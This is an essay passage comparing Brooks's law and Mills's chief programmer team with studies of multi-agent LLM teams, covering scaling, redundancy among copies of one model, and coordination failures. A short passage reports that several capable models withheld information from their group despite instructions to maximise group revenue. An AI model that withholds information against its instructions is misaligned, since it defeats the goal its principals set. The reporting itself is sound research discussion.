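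*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split the data for each problem equally among 2 to 100 agents, so that no agent could find the answer without the others, and required every agent to submit the complete answer. There were 30 problems at three levels. At the first level, one agent could collect everyone's partial results, for instance to find the largest number in a list. At the second, agents mostly needed information from their neighbours, as in a running total. At the third, such as sorting a list, any agent might need data from any other. As a baseline, a single agent received all the data. The table gives success rates for GPT-OSS-120B, one of three open-weight models tested, with the single agent's figure before the team's.

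| Agents | Level 1: collect results | Level 2: neighbours | Level 3: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% / 82.0% | 90.0% / 62.0% | 80.0% / 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% / 51.3% | 73.3% / 22.0% | 60.0% / 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% / 18.0% | 30.0% / 6.0% | 26.7% / 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% / 10.0% | 13.3% / 5.0% | 10.0% / 0% |

With two agents, a team lost between 15 and 49 per cent of the single agent's success rate, depending on the level. With fifty, it lost 80 per cent at the second level and 100 per cent at the third, where the single agent succeeded about one time in four. The amount of data grew with the team, which is why the single agent's success rate also fell. Testing Brooks's law would require adding agents to the same job, so the table does not test it. The table does show that dividing a job too big for one agent among many agents does not by itself make it manageable.

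For the strongest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, Liu and colleagues report how many messages passed between each pair of agents. From their figures, an agent in a team of ten sent about 11 messages over the whole task, and an agent in a team of a hundred sent about 14. If every pair had coordinated, the number for each agent would have risen about elevenfold. The communication burden Brooks described did not build up because the agents stopped communicating long before they had heard from everyone. One agent submitted its answer after contacting 28 of the 100 agents. In another run, 86 of 100 agents agreed on one answer and the rest submitted various others. People who need to agree and haven't done so tend to hold another meeting, which delays the schedule. These agents finished with wrong answers instead, so a director who tracked only the schedule would have missed the failure.

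In over a quarter of the runs that Liu and colleagues classified, agents had all the data and still computed the wrong answer, so poor communication was not the only problem. Liu and colleagues tested three open-weight models, which newer ones have overtaken, and left out closed models because of the cost. The percentages therefore probably overstate how badly the best current agents would do.

Better models might not solve the problem by themselves. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes eight models, no longer the newest, in a setting where the agents lost nothing by sharing information and were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. In the schedule model, c would be zero here and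 the best team size would have no limit, but that model leaves out the possibility that workers fail to pass on what they know. Explicit rules for communication roughly doubled the results of models that lacked the skill to cooperate, and small rewards for sharing helped those that were able to cooperate but did not.

### Dividing the work again

The simulations of Brooks's law left out the effort of dividing the work again. Agents can divide it again among themselves, or the director can do it for them.

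In a second experiment with the same jobs and models, Mieczkowski and colleagues let the agents choose their own subtasks and message one another about them. The median team ran at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times for the median team with assigned subtasks. The self-organised teams also had a median of 19 test failures along the way, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned subtasks. Sometimes two agents edited the same file at once and silently overwrote each other's work, or an agent rewrote a file that a teammate had already finished. Some agents began a subtask before the work it depended on existed, and in some rounds an agent sent messages without completing anything. As these teams grew, they used more tokens but did not get faster.

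This is the closest any of these experiments comes to Brooks's claim that extra workers can make a job take longer, but the test was small, with at most five agents and twenty subtasks whose dependencies the researchers had written down beforehand. The one advantage of self-organised teams was that another agent could pick up the remaining work when one was slow. This cut the median wait for the slowest agent from 2.64 seconds to 1.42, which was nowhere near enough to make up for the confusion.

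Carlini's agents also chose their own tasks, and this worked for most of the project. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same one, the version-control software forced the second to choose another. The agents had no orchestrator and exchanged no messages. They could divide the work this way because hundreds of separate tests were failing, so each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99 per cent of the test suite, each agent tried to compile a different small open source program.

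The arrangement stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which is effectively one very large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and then overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one. The claim files didn't help because they were designed to keep two agents from working on the same task, not to split one task into several.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. He wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the files compiled by the agents' compiler were not the problem. If it failed, the program could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault. This let each agent look for different bugs in different files. The method still missed faults that appeared only when the agents'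 compiler had compiled both files of a particular pair, and finding those took a further technique.

The agents could not have continued in parallel until somebody found a new way to divide the work, and Carlini found it. His effort did not grow with the number of agents, since the same program would have worked for 16 or 60. In Brooks's account, dividing the work again takes some of every worker's time, while here it took Carlini some thought and an unknown number of hours. But his solution depended on having a correct compiler to compare against, and most projects have no finished version of what they are building. Without one, a director has to find another way to divide the work or leave most of the agents idle.

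Working without communicating also caused problems for Carlini's agents. He notes that code written by language models often duplicates existing functions, and he assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to prevent this. He tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining faults but did not fully succeed. The developer Simon Willison (2026) reported on his blog that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. This is only one project, and there was no run by a single agent or a smaller team to compare it with, so nobody knows how much of the speed came from having 16 agents.

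### The claim that AI repeals Brooks's law

In a May 2026 commentary for *Fortune*, *The 50-year-old law that governed every software company just broke*, the investor Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and the Berkeley professor Abhishek Nagaraj argued that AI has made Brooks's law more or less irrelevant. They wrote that spending more could never speed up software development, because each new programmer added training and communication, but that companies building AI models have escaped this limit. These companies' models improve with more data and computing power, so a small team can spend a great deal of money productively. As evidence, Casado and Nagaraj cite internal data showing that the larger AI companies have nearly three times as much revenue per employee as other software and technology companies.

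The argument concerns companies that build AI models and barely touches on teams of agents. Even for those companies, it does not show that Brooks's law is false, because the law is about adding people, and a company that buys computing power and keeps its team small is not adding any. Such a company avoids the law by making a product whose quality depends less on the number of programmers. Brooks might have approved, given how much he preferred small teams. Revenue per employee is also a poor measure of how fast a team works, because it depends on demand and prices, and the companies cited (OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor) are among the most successful of their generation.

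A stronger version of the claim is that a company can now buy programming labour almost as it buys computing power, and that the new workers can read the whole project's notes in minutes. The evidence supports much of this. Adding agents no longer takes experienced colleagues away from their work, which is what made late additions so dangerous in simulations of human projects. For work that divides cleanly, such as hundreds of separate failing tests, more agents probably do finish sooner, and the main question is how much they cost. For sequential work, extra agents are as useless as extra people, and on the Minecraft tasks they made results considerably worse. Between these extremes, the result depends on how well the work is divided, and teams in the experiments did better when the agents were not left to divide it themselves.

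Nobody in these studies added agents to a late project, so the studies test the effect of team size, not Brooks's law itself. Judging by the overhead described above, agents added late should delay a project mainly when they interfere with those already working, by overwriting files or breaking working features, or when the director has to stop other work to find them something to do. Both problems can happen on any project, but adding an agent does not automatically cause them, whereas a new programmer needed a month of training.

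Carlini used the compiler as a test for each model in the Claude 4 series. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any real large project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. So a team's results can improve greatly because each worker has improved, with no change in how the team coordinates. But a better model can also do more alone, which leaves less for the other agents to add.

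Unlike Brooks's managers, a director can also copy a project, put four agents on one copy and sixteen on the other, and keep the better result. If the extra agents do harm, the director can stop them the same afternoon and discard their work, whereas a manager cannot easily undo hiring six programmers. The comparison takes tokens and the time of somebody who can tell which result is better.

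## How many independent workers a group of identical agents contains

The schedule model assumes that each new worker adds something, then subtracts the time spent on training and coordination. The assumption is usually safe for people. Ten people looking for faults in a design have had ten different careers, so some will notice what the others miss. Ten copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to give the same answers and make the same mistakes. Brooks had no reason to consider this loss. A team of agents could spend no time on training or coordination and still produce little more than one agent would.

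### Coordination, effort and redundancy

Ringelmann found that when people pulled a rope together, each pulled with less force as the group grew. Psychologists attribute this, now called the Ringelmann effect, to poor coordination and to reduced effort, known as social loafing. For example, people may waste some of their force by pulling at slightly different moments, or pull less hard because they feel that their own contribution will not matter.

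Redundancy is a separate problem that matters when the product is information, such as an answer, a judgment of a design or a list of faults. Two people who give exactly the same answer to a question have produced only one answer, whereas two people who pull a rope in exactly the same way are twice as strong as one.

Better coordination would not make copies of one model less alike, but agents also have coordination problems. Some have overwritten one another's files, and *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports that groups of language models overreacted and kept switching more than human groups did when members had imperfect information about the group.

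### Effective team size

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, proposed a way to measure redundancy. The effective team size is the number of independent workers whose combined evidence would equal that of a group of partly redundant agents. They borrowed the formula from survey statistics. A pollster who questions ten members of one family learns less than one who questions ten strangers, because relatives tend to have similar opinions. Let ρ measure how alike any two answers are, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for perfect copies. Then N answers are worth

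N_eff = N / (1 + (N-1)ρ).

Ten agents are equivalent to ten independent workers if the correlation ρ between them is 0, and to one if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 1.8 independent workers, and adding more agents can never raise that number above two.

Since ρ may change as the group grows, Bertalanič and Fortuna model it as c × N^(-β), which gives

N_eff = N / (1 + c(N-1)N^(-β)).

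Here c sets how alike the agents are and is unrelated to the coordination cost in the schedule model. β sets how quickly that likeness fades as the team grows. When β is near zero, the effective team size can never exceed 1/c. When β is between zero and one, the effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly. With β at 0.25, for example, a large team needs about sixteen times as many agents to double its effective size. The effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents only when β reaches one, and none of the 44 measured configurations came close to that.

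### Thirty agents on the same question

The main experiment used up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on three sets of questions: 724 hard four-option questions (MMLU-Hard), 1,017 arithmetic problems with numerical answers (GSM-Hard) and 198 four-option graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, it read the other agents' answers before revising. In the self-correction condition, it read only its own previous answer. In the placebo condition, it read answers to unrelated questions. The most common final answer became the team's answer.

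Bertalanič and Fortuna calculated the effective team size from the spread of final answers, so that a unanimous team counts as one worker and a team split evenly between two answers counts as two. For debates about arithmetic they found c = 0.57 and β = 0.014. With 30 agents, N^(-β) is 0.954, so ρ is 0.57 × 0.954, or 0.544. The effective team size is then 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.544), which is 1.79, the same as the value they measured. For self-correction, c was 0.34 and β was 0.252. The formula gives these effective team sizes for arithmetic:

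| Agents | Debate | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 5.8 |

Going from five debating agents to thirty adds about a quarter of an independent worker.

A director can estimate c and β by running teams of two, three and five on at least 200 questions, calculating the average effective size of each, and finding the values of c and β that fit best. From pilots like these, Bertalanič and Fortuna predicted the effective size of teams of 7 to 30 with an average error of 5.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, and no more than 12 per cent for two other small models. They did not test larger teams, and they recommend a new pilot for those. The method also requires classifying answers as the same or different, which is easy for numbers and much harder for design documents.

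The next table gives c for debating teams and the measured effective size of the largest team. The largest team had 30 agents, except for Qwen3-8B, where it had five. β was zero or very close to zero in every case.

| Model | MMLU-Hard | GSM-Hard | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 / 1.12 | 0.57 / 1.79 | 0.81 / 1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 / 1.21 | 0.47 / 1.94 | 0.55 / 1.21 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.71 / 1.39 | 0.38 / 2.45 | 0.57 / 1.56 |
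| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.96 / 1.04 | 0.77 / 1.24 | 0.97 / 1.03 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 1.00 / 1.02 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | no estimate | 0.95 / 1.04 | 0.86 / 1.10 |
| First three models mixed | 0.54 / 1.34 | 0.35 / 2.25 | 0.56 / 1.27 |

The stronger models in the table are generally more redundant. This is partly because Bertalanič and Fortuna's measure treats agreement as redundancy, and agents that are all right also agree. Thirty independent experts who gave the same answer to an easy question would look redundant too. Because the questions have four options, the measure also can't exceed four, however independent the agents are.

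A second calculation therefore uses whether the agents were right or wrong on the same questions. On arithmetic, this removes most of the advantage of self-correction. The c for self-correction rises to 0.72 and its β falls almost to zero, so 30 agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Much of the diversity in the first calculation came from agents giving different wrong numbers.

### Agreement and accuracy

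Debate made agents more alike, but the team was no more accurate than with self-correction. On arithmetic, one Qwen2.5-7B agent was right 10 per cent of the time, thirty debating agents 26.4 per cent, and thirty that revised alone 28.2 per cent. On the other two sets, neither method gained more than about three percentage points. Debating agents did learn from one another. In teams of ten working on arithmetic, agents with a wrong answer switched to a correct majority's answer 79 per cent of the time, while agents with the right answer switched to a wrong majority's answer 24 per cent of the time. On MMLU-Hard, agents with the right answer switched 60 per cent of the time.

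This makes a unanimous verdict weaker evidence than it looks. On the science questions, 76 per cent of the debates ended in a unanimous answer and 48 per cent in a unanimous wrong answer, so nearly two thirds of the unanimous verdicts were wrong. A better model would be wrong less often, but a director still could not treat thirty matching answers as thirty independent confirmations.

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared groups of three and five agents on logic puzzles, using four families of models. After discussion, the groups of three scored 0.789 on average and the groups of five 0.798, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In the paper's main experiments, agents followed wrong peers in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

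Bertalanič and Fortuna also applied a version of their formula to older experiments in which groups of people pulled ropes, shouted or mapped a crisis. For people, ρ was between 0.02 and 0.35, compared with 0.56 to 0.85 for debating agents. The human figures measure how much a group produced, while the agents' figures measure how often answers coincided, so the comparison does not show that people think more independently than agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna did not give groups of people the questions they gave the agents.

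They also did not test agents with tools or different roles. A coding agent that runs a test gets evidence from outside the model, which should make its answer depend less on the training it shares with the other agents.

### Agents with different evidence

Copies of one model should be less redundant if each sees something different. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), of NTT Research and Harvard, describe a game in which agents try to identify a hidden flag from a list of 28 countries. Each agent sees only a random fragment, a sixteenth of the flag. In the main experiment, copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o talked in pairs. One agent named a country and gave a reason, and the other added the message to its memory, which held at most eight messages. They ran groups of 4 to 128 agents, 40 times for each size, and measured the share of agents that named the right country at the end.

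Talking helped the agents, and their accuracy peaked in groups of 16. Larger groups saw more of the flag but were less accurate because they often split between countries. In groups of four, around 30 per cent of runs ended with nearly all the agents agreeing on the wrong country. This never happened in groups of 128, but nearly 60 per cent of their runs ended in a split, usually between the right country and a plausible rival. In one series with the French flag, four agents had too little evidence, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru.

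Pavlova and Tanaka explain this by the chance that a group contains a fragment that points clearly to a rival country. If one fragment in ten does, a group of four has none 66 per cent of the time, a group of sixteen 19 per cent of the time, and a group of sixty-four almost never. Agents whose fragment seems decisive mostly keep their answer, while the others copy what they hear. A large group therefore has stubborn agents on both sides, and neither side can persuade the other.

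This explains the splits better than it explains the peak. The mathematical model has no best group size when the mix of evidence is fixed. It has one only when it uses the mix measured in each run, and that size is 32. The peak at 16 probably depends on the AI model, the flags and the rules for talking, so it is a poor guide for other work. In a statement carried by destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?*, Tanaka compared adding agents to hiring people, which does not automatically make a company more effective. The comparison with Brooks is loose because the added agents needed no training and the problem was conflicting evidence, not delay.

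A split at least shows a director who reads the agents' answers that something needs checking. When the agents agree on a country, the director can't tell from their agreement alone whether it is the right one.

### Mixing different models

Different models should make different mistakes, so a mixed team may contain more independent workers. In a version of the Flag Game where eight agents could see one another's answers, Pavlova and Tanaka found that teams combining GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams of either model alone. The two models were about equally accurate on single fragments, but GPT-4o's wrong guesses usually fitted the fragment, while GPT-5.4's more often did not. GPT-5.4 was also more likely to consider other countries that fitted an ambiguous fragment instead of accepting one that other agents had named.

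Bertalanič and Fortuna report that only mixing model families raised the ceiling on effective team size in their experiments, but the measured gain was small. On MMLU-Hard, 30 agents from three families were worth 1.34 independent workers, compared with 1.12 without mixing, although the ceiling estimated from the fitted c was 1.86. Their formula fits mixed teams less well, with an average error of 27 per cent when they predicted large teams from small ones. Two agents from different families also agreed almost as much as two from the same family, scoring 0.76 and 0.82 on the paper's agreement scale.

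A mixed team is not necessarily more accurate either. On arithmetic it scored 32.0 per cent and the Qwen2.5-7B team 26.4 per cent, but on MMLU-Hard it scored 44.5 per cent and the Qwen team 57.9 per cent. The mixed teams answered smaller sets of questions, so these figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a vote counts weak members as much as strong ones, so a director who adds a worse model for variety may lower the team's accuracy more than the variety raises it.

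### One agent with the whole budget

A group may also look better than one agent only because it does more thinking in total. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) controlled for this by giving a single agent and five kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working out an answer. The teams included a chain of workers, parallel workers with different subtasks or roles, a debate, and several independent attempts with a judge. The paper tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions that require several facts in sequence.

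According to one mathematical argument, an ideal single agent with all the material is at least as good as an ideal team. An agent's message to another is based on what the sender has seen, so it cannot contain more information about the answer than that material does. A single agent with the same material could work out the message for itself. The argument fails if a model uses a long or cluttered context badly, in which case a team that filters the material may do better. It also assumes that the single agent sees everything the team sees, which is false when separate agents open different files or run different tests.

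With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 per cent and the best kind of team, the debate, 38.0 per cent. With only 100 tokens, debate scored 37.0 per cent and the single agent 29.0, but Tran and Kiela consider that budget too small for useful reasoning. Teams also did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of questions, scoring 66 per cent to the single agent's 60 at 500 tokens. This may be partly because a single Gemini call tends to stop well short of its token budget, while a team makes several calls and so thinks more. The result is strong evidence against using several agents to reason about the same short question. It is less relevant to a director who has spare tokens and wants the answer sooner.

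### Where repetition pays

Repeated attempts are most useful when a test, compiler or proof checker can verify the answer, because one success is then enough. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance, thirty independent attempts succeed at least once 96 per cent of the time. If the thirty count as only six independent ones, this falls to 47 per cent, and if they count as 1.8, to about 17 per cent. This is a rough use of effective team size, but it shows why agents searching for a solution should usually make their first attempts without reading one another's. Sharing answers early makes the attempts more alike, and they do not need to agree when each can be checked.

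Repetition also helps somewhat with checking. The gains from self-correction on arithmetic show that a model can catch some of its own mistakes on a second look, so a second copy should help catch errors that vary from one attempt to the next. It is much less likely to catch a mistake that comes from the training both copies share. To catch those mistakes, a director needs a different model, a test or a person.

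Giving many copies the same problem is mostly waste when nobody can verify the answer and the director has to rely on the copies' vote. Twenty copies that recommend the same database give the director one opinion at twenty times the price. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that strong models should work in parallel on separate problems instead of forming a team on each one, because accuracy would be nearly the same and far more problems would get done, though they did not test this with the strongest models. Twenty agents repairing twenty unrelated faults can do the work of twenty workers even if they all think alike. But if, for example, the model handles dates wrongly, the same error may appear in every repair that involves a date, and another copy reviewing the repairs may well approve them all.

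## The chief programmer team and its trial at the New York Times

Harlan Mills proposed a programming team in which almost everyone has a different job and one person is responsible for the program. Brooks took up the idea because a few excellent programmers would be too slow to build a large system, however coherent their design. A team of thirty copies of one AI model is nearly the opposite of what Mills proposed, because its workers are all of the same kind.

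Brooks kept hearing young managers say that they would rather have a small team of first-class programmers than a project with hundreds of mediocre ones. He agreed, and reasoned that if a project of 200 people has 25 managers who are its best programmers, the company should fire the other 175 and put the managers back to programming. But 25 people are still too many for a close team, which by common consent should not exceed ten. Even the original 200 were too few for the largest systems, since the 5,000 man-years of OS/360 would have taken them 25 years.

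He then estimated how long ten excellent people would need for OS/360. He assumed that they were seven times as productive as mediocre programmers, and that they gained another factor of seven because a small team has less to communicate:

5,000 / (10 × 7 × 7) ≈ 10 years.

Brooks meant both factors of seven as upper bounds. If the ten programmers were only three times as productive as mediocre ones, they would need 24 years. Even ten years was too long, because newer technology might make the system obsolete before they finished it.

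### One surgeon and nine helpers

Mills proposed giving each segment of a large job to its own surgical team. Brooks added all the support roles he could think of, so the ten-person version is partly his own.

| Member | Work |
|---|---|
| Surgeon (Mills's chief programmer) | Specifies, designs, writes, tests and documents the program |
| Copilot | Discusses and criticises the design, knows all the code, often speaks for the team to other teams, and can take over from the surgeon |
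| Administrator | Handles money, people, space and machines, though the surgeon has the last word |
| Editor | Reworks the surgeon's drafts of the documentation and oversees their production |
| Two secretaries | Work for the administrator and the editor |
| Program clerk | Keeps the code and the output of every run in a library |
| Toolsmith | Builds and maintains the special tools that this surgeon wants |
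| Tester | Devises test cases from the specifications and test data for daily debugging |
| Language lawyer | Finds efficient ways to do difficult things in the programming language, often for two or three surgeons |

The copilot may write code but is not responsible for any of it. Brooks considered the program clerk vital to Mills's idea. Programmers usually treated their code and failed runs as private, but in Mills's team these belonged to the whole team, and the clerk filed them where every member could read them.

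Brooks compared the surgeon and copilot with an ordinary pair of programmers, who divide the problem between them as equals. The ordinary pair have to agree on how to allot memory and disk access, and their interests can conflict, for instance over whose part of the program gives up memory for a buffer. They have to talk out each disagreement or compromise. The surgeon and copilot both know the whole design and all the code, so neither has a separate part to protect, and the surgeon settles any disagreement.

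Specialisation also simplifies communication in the rest of the team. Ten equals sharing a design form 45 pairs that may need to talk. An editor and a toolsmith share no design decisions, so each can deal mainly with the surgeon. If every helper needed regular contact only with the surgeon, the team would have nine links.

Ten people draw salaries, but only the surgeon designs and writes the program. To break even, the surgeon and nine helpers have to produce as much as ten people in an ordinary team. This is easier because ordinary programmers also spend time on filing, testing and paperwork, but the method still depends heavily on how good the surgeon is.

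### The newspaper's information bank

The trial that Baker reported in 1972 was a contract that IBM's Federal Systems Division did for *The New York Times*. *Organizing for Structured Programming*, Baker's later paper on how the division spread the new methods, gives the dates as 1969 to 1971.

The newspaper wanted to give its editorial staff access to its clipping file, known as the morgue, through computer terminals. A user picked index terms from a thesaurus, combined them with "and", "or" and "not", and could narrow the search by date, page or type of article. The program returned abstracts, and the user could then view the full article, photographed on microfiche, through one of four television cameras. The system served 64 local terminals and up to 120 remote lines, and it needed other programs to maintain the files, enter index data, produce statistics and control access.

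The team was much closer to Mills's original idea than to Brooks's list. Its permanent core was a chief programmer, a backup programmer and a librarian, who did the program clerk's work. A system analyst also wrote programs, and a project manager looked after the contract. Five other programmers joined for particular tasks. Nobody had the title of toolsmith or tester, and the backup programmer adapted the library software and wrote the test plans. A programmer technician served as librarian at first, but the work required no knowledge of programming, so a secretary took it over after two weeks of training.

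Baker recorded how everybody spent their time, in man-months:

| Work | Chief | Backup | Analyst | Five other programmers | Manager, secretary and technician | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 2.5 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 12.0 |
| System design | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Detailed design, coding and testing | 12.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 28.5 | 0 | 64.5 |
| Documentation | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 11.0 |
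| Library and secretarial work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Management | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 11.0 | 16.5 |
| Total | 24.0 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 32.5 | 25.5 | 132.0 |

The chief programmer did less than a third of the system design and less than a fifth of the detailed design, coding and testing. In Brooks's version, the system is the product of one mind, or at most two acting together. At the Times, three people shared the design almost equally, and eight wrote code. The chief kept control by specifying the parts, writing critical ones and integrating the rest. The trial is therefore evidence for a small team under a strong technical leader, but it provides little evidence about a single author with nine assistants.

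Four of the five extra programmers spent only three to five man-months each on the project, which is relevant to Brooks's law. Baker wrote that those who worked on the main retrieval program quickly learned enough about its interface to write working code. By then the chief and backup had written the control program, so each newcomer could add a separate function and test it inside a running system. This is about the most favourable case for adding people late, because the original team had already divided the work and newcomers had to learn an interface rather than the whole project.

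### Speed and errors

The team delivered 83,324 lines of source code, of which Baker classed about 6 per cent as hard and 35 per cent as easy. He calculated that the team produced 65 lines per person per day, counting only detailed design, coding and testing. The figure fell to 47 when he included system design and documentation, to 43 when he added the librarian's time, and to 35 when he counted all the team's work except requirements analysis.

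Brooks mentions a reported rate of 1,000 statements per man-year for industrial teams. The newspaper project took 11 man-years, so the team produced about 7,600 lines per man-year, more than seven times as many. This comparison overstates the team's advantage, because its lines include job control statements, which tell the computer how to run the programs, and the industrial figure covers software that companies had to generalise, test and document for many users. Baker compared the project with similar ones that IBM had organised conventionally, and concluded only that chief programmer teams should probably be able to double normal productivity.

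The testing went unusually well. An independent acceptance test of the file maintenance programs found no errors, and Baker reported none in the months of use that followed. About five weeks of functional and performance tests on the rest of the system found errors, but they were small, did not affect the basic logic and were mostly in the newest code. The system also met its performance targets on a smaller computer than the team had set them for. The specification went through six revisions, some after programming was well advanced.

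Brooks read Baker's article and called the results "phenomenally good". Baker wrote in 1972 that the finished system was operating successfully and that its users had accepted it. His later paper describes what became of the method, but not of the information bank. The claims about quality therefore rest on the developers' own account from soon after delivery, too early to show how expensive the system was to maintain.

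### Was it the team or the tools?

One success is weak evidence that a method works in general. Baker also acknowledged that the team was relatively experienced and performed above average, and he allowed for this by claiming only a doubling. Within about three years the division had used chief programmer teams extensively, on projects of up to roughly 100,000 lines, which partly answers the objection. But Baker withheld most of the measurements as business secrets, so outsiders could not check how these teams had done.

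It is also hard to tell how much the team structure contributed, because the project introduced three other practices at the same time:

- The program library kept the current code and past runs where everybody could see them.
- Structured programming restricted programmers to a few simple forms, mainly sequences, choices and loops, so that a reader could follow the code from top to bottom without jumping around.
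- Top-down development meant writing the controlling parts first, with dummy versions of everything below them, so that the team could run and test the system from early on.

The division's figures suggest that these practices can produce large gains without a chief programmer. It wrote simulation software for the Apollo ground crews using none of the new methods and produced 1,161 bytes of new code per man-month. On comparable work for Skylab, it used the library, structured programming and top-down development and produced 3,756 bytes per man-month. Baker lists no chief programmer team for either project and says that the staff, their experience and the management were substantially the same on both.

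Baker conceded that practice on similar work may explain some of this improvement. But he noted that another group also moved from Apollo to Skylab on comparable work, using only a library both times, and its productivity fell from 1,547 to 841 bytes per man-month. Two pairs of projects are too few to show how much each practice contributed. Still, the Skylab gain was more than threefold, whereas Baker expected chief programmer teams, which included all of these practices, to double productivity. He published no figure that separates the chief programmer's contribution from that of the other practices.

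### The supply of surgeons

Mills's method needs an unusual person to lead every team. Baker found chief programmers harder to choose than he had expected, because they had to be creative, technically strong, and able to manage people and answer to a customer. He suggested that candidates should serve on a team, for example as backup programmer, before leading one. In contract work, the customer could take up so much of the chief's time that many teams added a program manager to handle everything non-technical.

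Defenders of the method can reply that it makes better use of scarce talent than the usual arrangement. Baker had observed that companies promoted their best programmers into management, where they no longer programmed, and left the detailed work to people with a few years' experience. A chief programmer could rise in rank and keep writing code. IBM's *Improved Programming Technologies* (1974), an overview of the new methods, adds that junior programmers learn from working beside senior ones who review everything they write. The backup also protects the project against losing its chief. In the newspaper trial, the backup ran the project successfully while the chief was away.

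The argument from talent relies on the tenfold gap that Sackman, Erikson and Grant measured between the best and worst programmers. This is weak support for the team, because a manager choosing a surgeon needs to know how the best programmer compares with a typical one, and comparing with the worst exaggerates the difference. If the speeds in a group were spread evenly from 1 to 10, the average would be 5.5, and the best programmer would be less than twice as fast as the average one. The same data showed no correlation between experience and performance, but Brooks doubted that this held everywhere and wanted surgeons with ten years' experience. Baker cited other studies in which the programmers' experience and ability were the biggest factors in predicting cost.

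A smaller gap in talent would make the small team of equals even slower, and the estimate for OS/360 would rise well above ten years. The smaller gap would mainly weaken the financial case for giving one programmer nine helpers. Much of the remaining case for the chief programmer team is that a design should come from one mind, which doesn't require the chief programmer to be ten times as fast as anyone else.

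### Working under a chief

Programmers did not always like the subordinate jobs. Baker reported that people had great difficulty accepting the role of backup programmer, and he blamed the name for suggesting second-best. The backup was supposed to be a peer with whom the chief could argue freely, and Baker thought the chief should be able to refuse a candidate. People who joined late could also become dissatisfied, and morale could suffer, if the first programmers had already designed everything in detail and written the key code, leaving only trivial work. Baker recommended settling the modules and their interfaces early, designing in detail only the parts that carried serious risks, and leaving the rest to the newcomers. He warned that a manager who did this might discover too late that one of the remaining parts was hard.

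Brooks asked whether a few designers would become an aristocracy who left the others no creative work. He replied that deciding how to build a system takes as much invention as deciding what it should do, so the people who carry out a design still have plenty to invent. This is a fair defence of separating the architect of a large system from its builders. It does not apply inside a surgical team, because the surgeon decides both what the program does and how it works. Even the copilot, who can advise on any part of the program, makes no decisions. Baker's looser arrangement, in which other programmers design and write well-defined functions, gives them more to do but moves away from having a single author.

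### From one team to many

Brooks's plan for a project of 200 people, with 20 surgeons under one system architect, eases coordination but leaves the schedule far too long for the biggest systems. If surgical teams had doubled productivity, as Baker expected, OS/360 would have taken 2,500 man-years, or twelve and a half years for 200 people. To finish within the four years from 1963 to 1966, IBM would have needed 625 people in about 62 teams, with nearly 1,900 pairs of surgeons. The teams would have greatly reduced the need for coordination, but there would still have been far more of it than one architect could follow in detail.

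IBM's answer was a tree of teams. The top team writes the upper part of the program and leaves dummy units where the lower parts will go. Each dummy goes to a team at the next level, which may leave dummies of its own for the teams below it. Every chief is responsible for their own team and for the chiefs directly below them, so a chief near the top has to both write code and supervise other chiefs.

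Baker preferred this to letting several teams build separate subsystems and join them later, but he found this approach harder. A larger trial he had begun ran into trouble because other people were still defining the equipment the software would run on. The top team could not settle the upper levels of a program while the machine kept changing. On the largest project he knew of, with 400,000 lines of code, the developers had succeeded by building major subsystems in parallel and integrating them in a nearly conventional way.

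Baker also limited a single team to about eight people, because the chief and backup could not properly supervise more. He estimated that such a team could write perhaps 20,000 lines in its first year and more than 30,000 in each later year. With eight people on the team throughout, that is 2,500 lines per person in the first year, a third of the rate in the newspaper trial. Teams start small and spend much of their first year on design, which explains some of the difference. The remaining difference suggests that Baker did not expect other teams to repeat the trial's results.

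### What outlasted the team

By 1980 the division was emphasising other methods, which *The management of software engineering* (Mills, 1980) introduced without mentioning the chief programmer team. They included mathematical training, successive refinement of the design, libraries and peer inspection. The paper's leading example was software for a Navy helicopter and ship system, which took more than 200 person-years. The developers made 45 deliveries over four years, all on time and under budget. Mills still wanted to keep a design under intellectual control, but he now looked for that control in methods that a whole division could learn.

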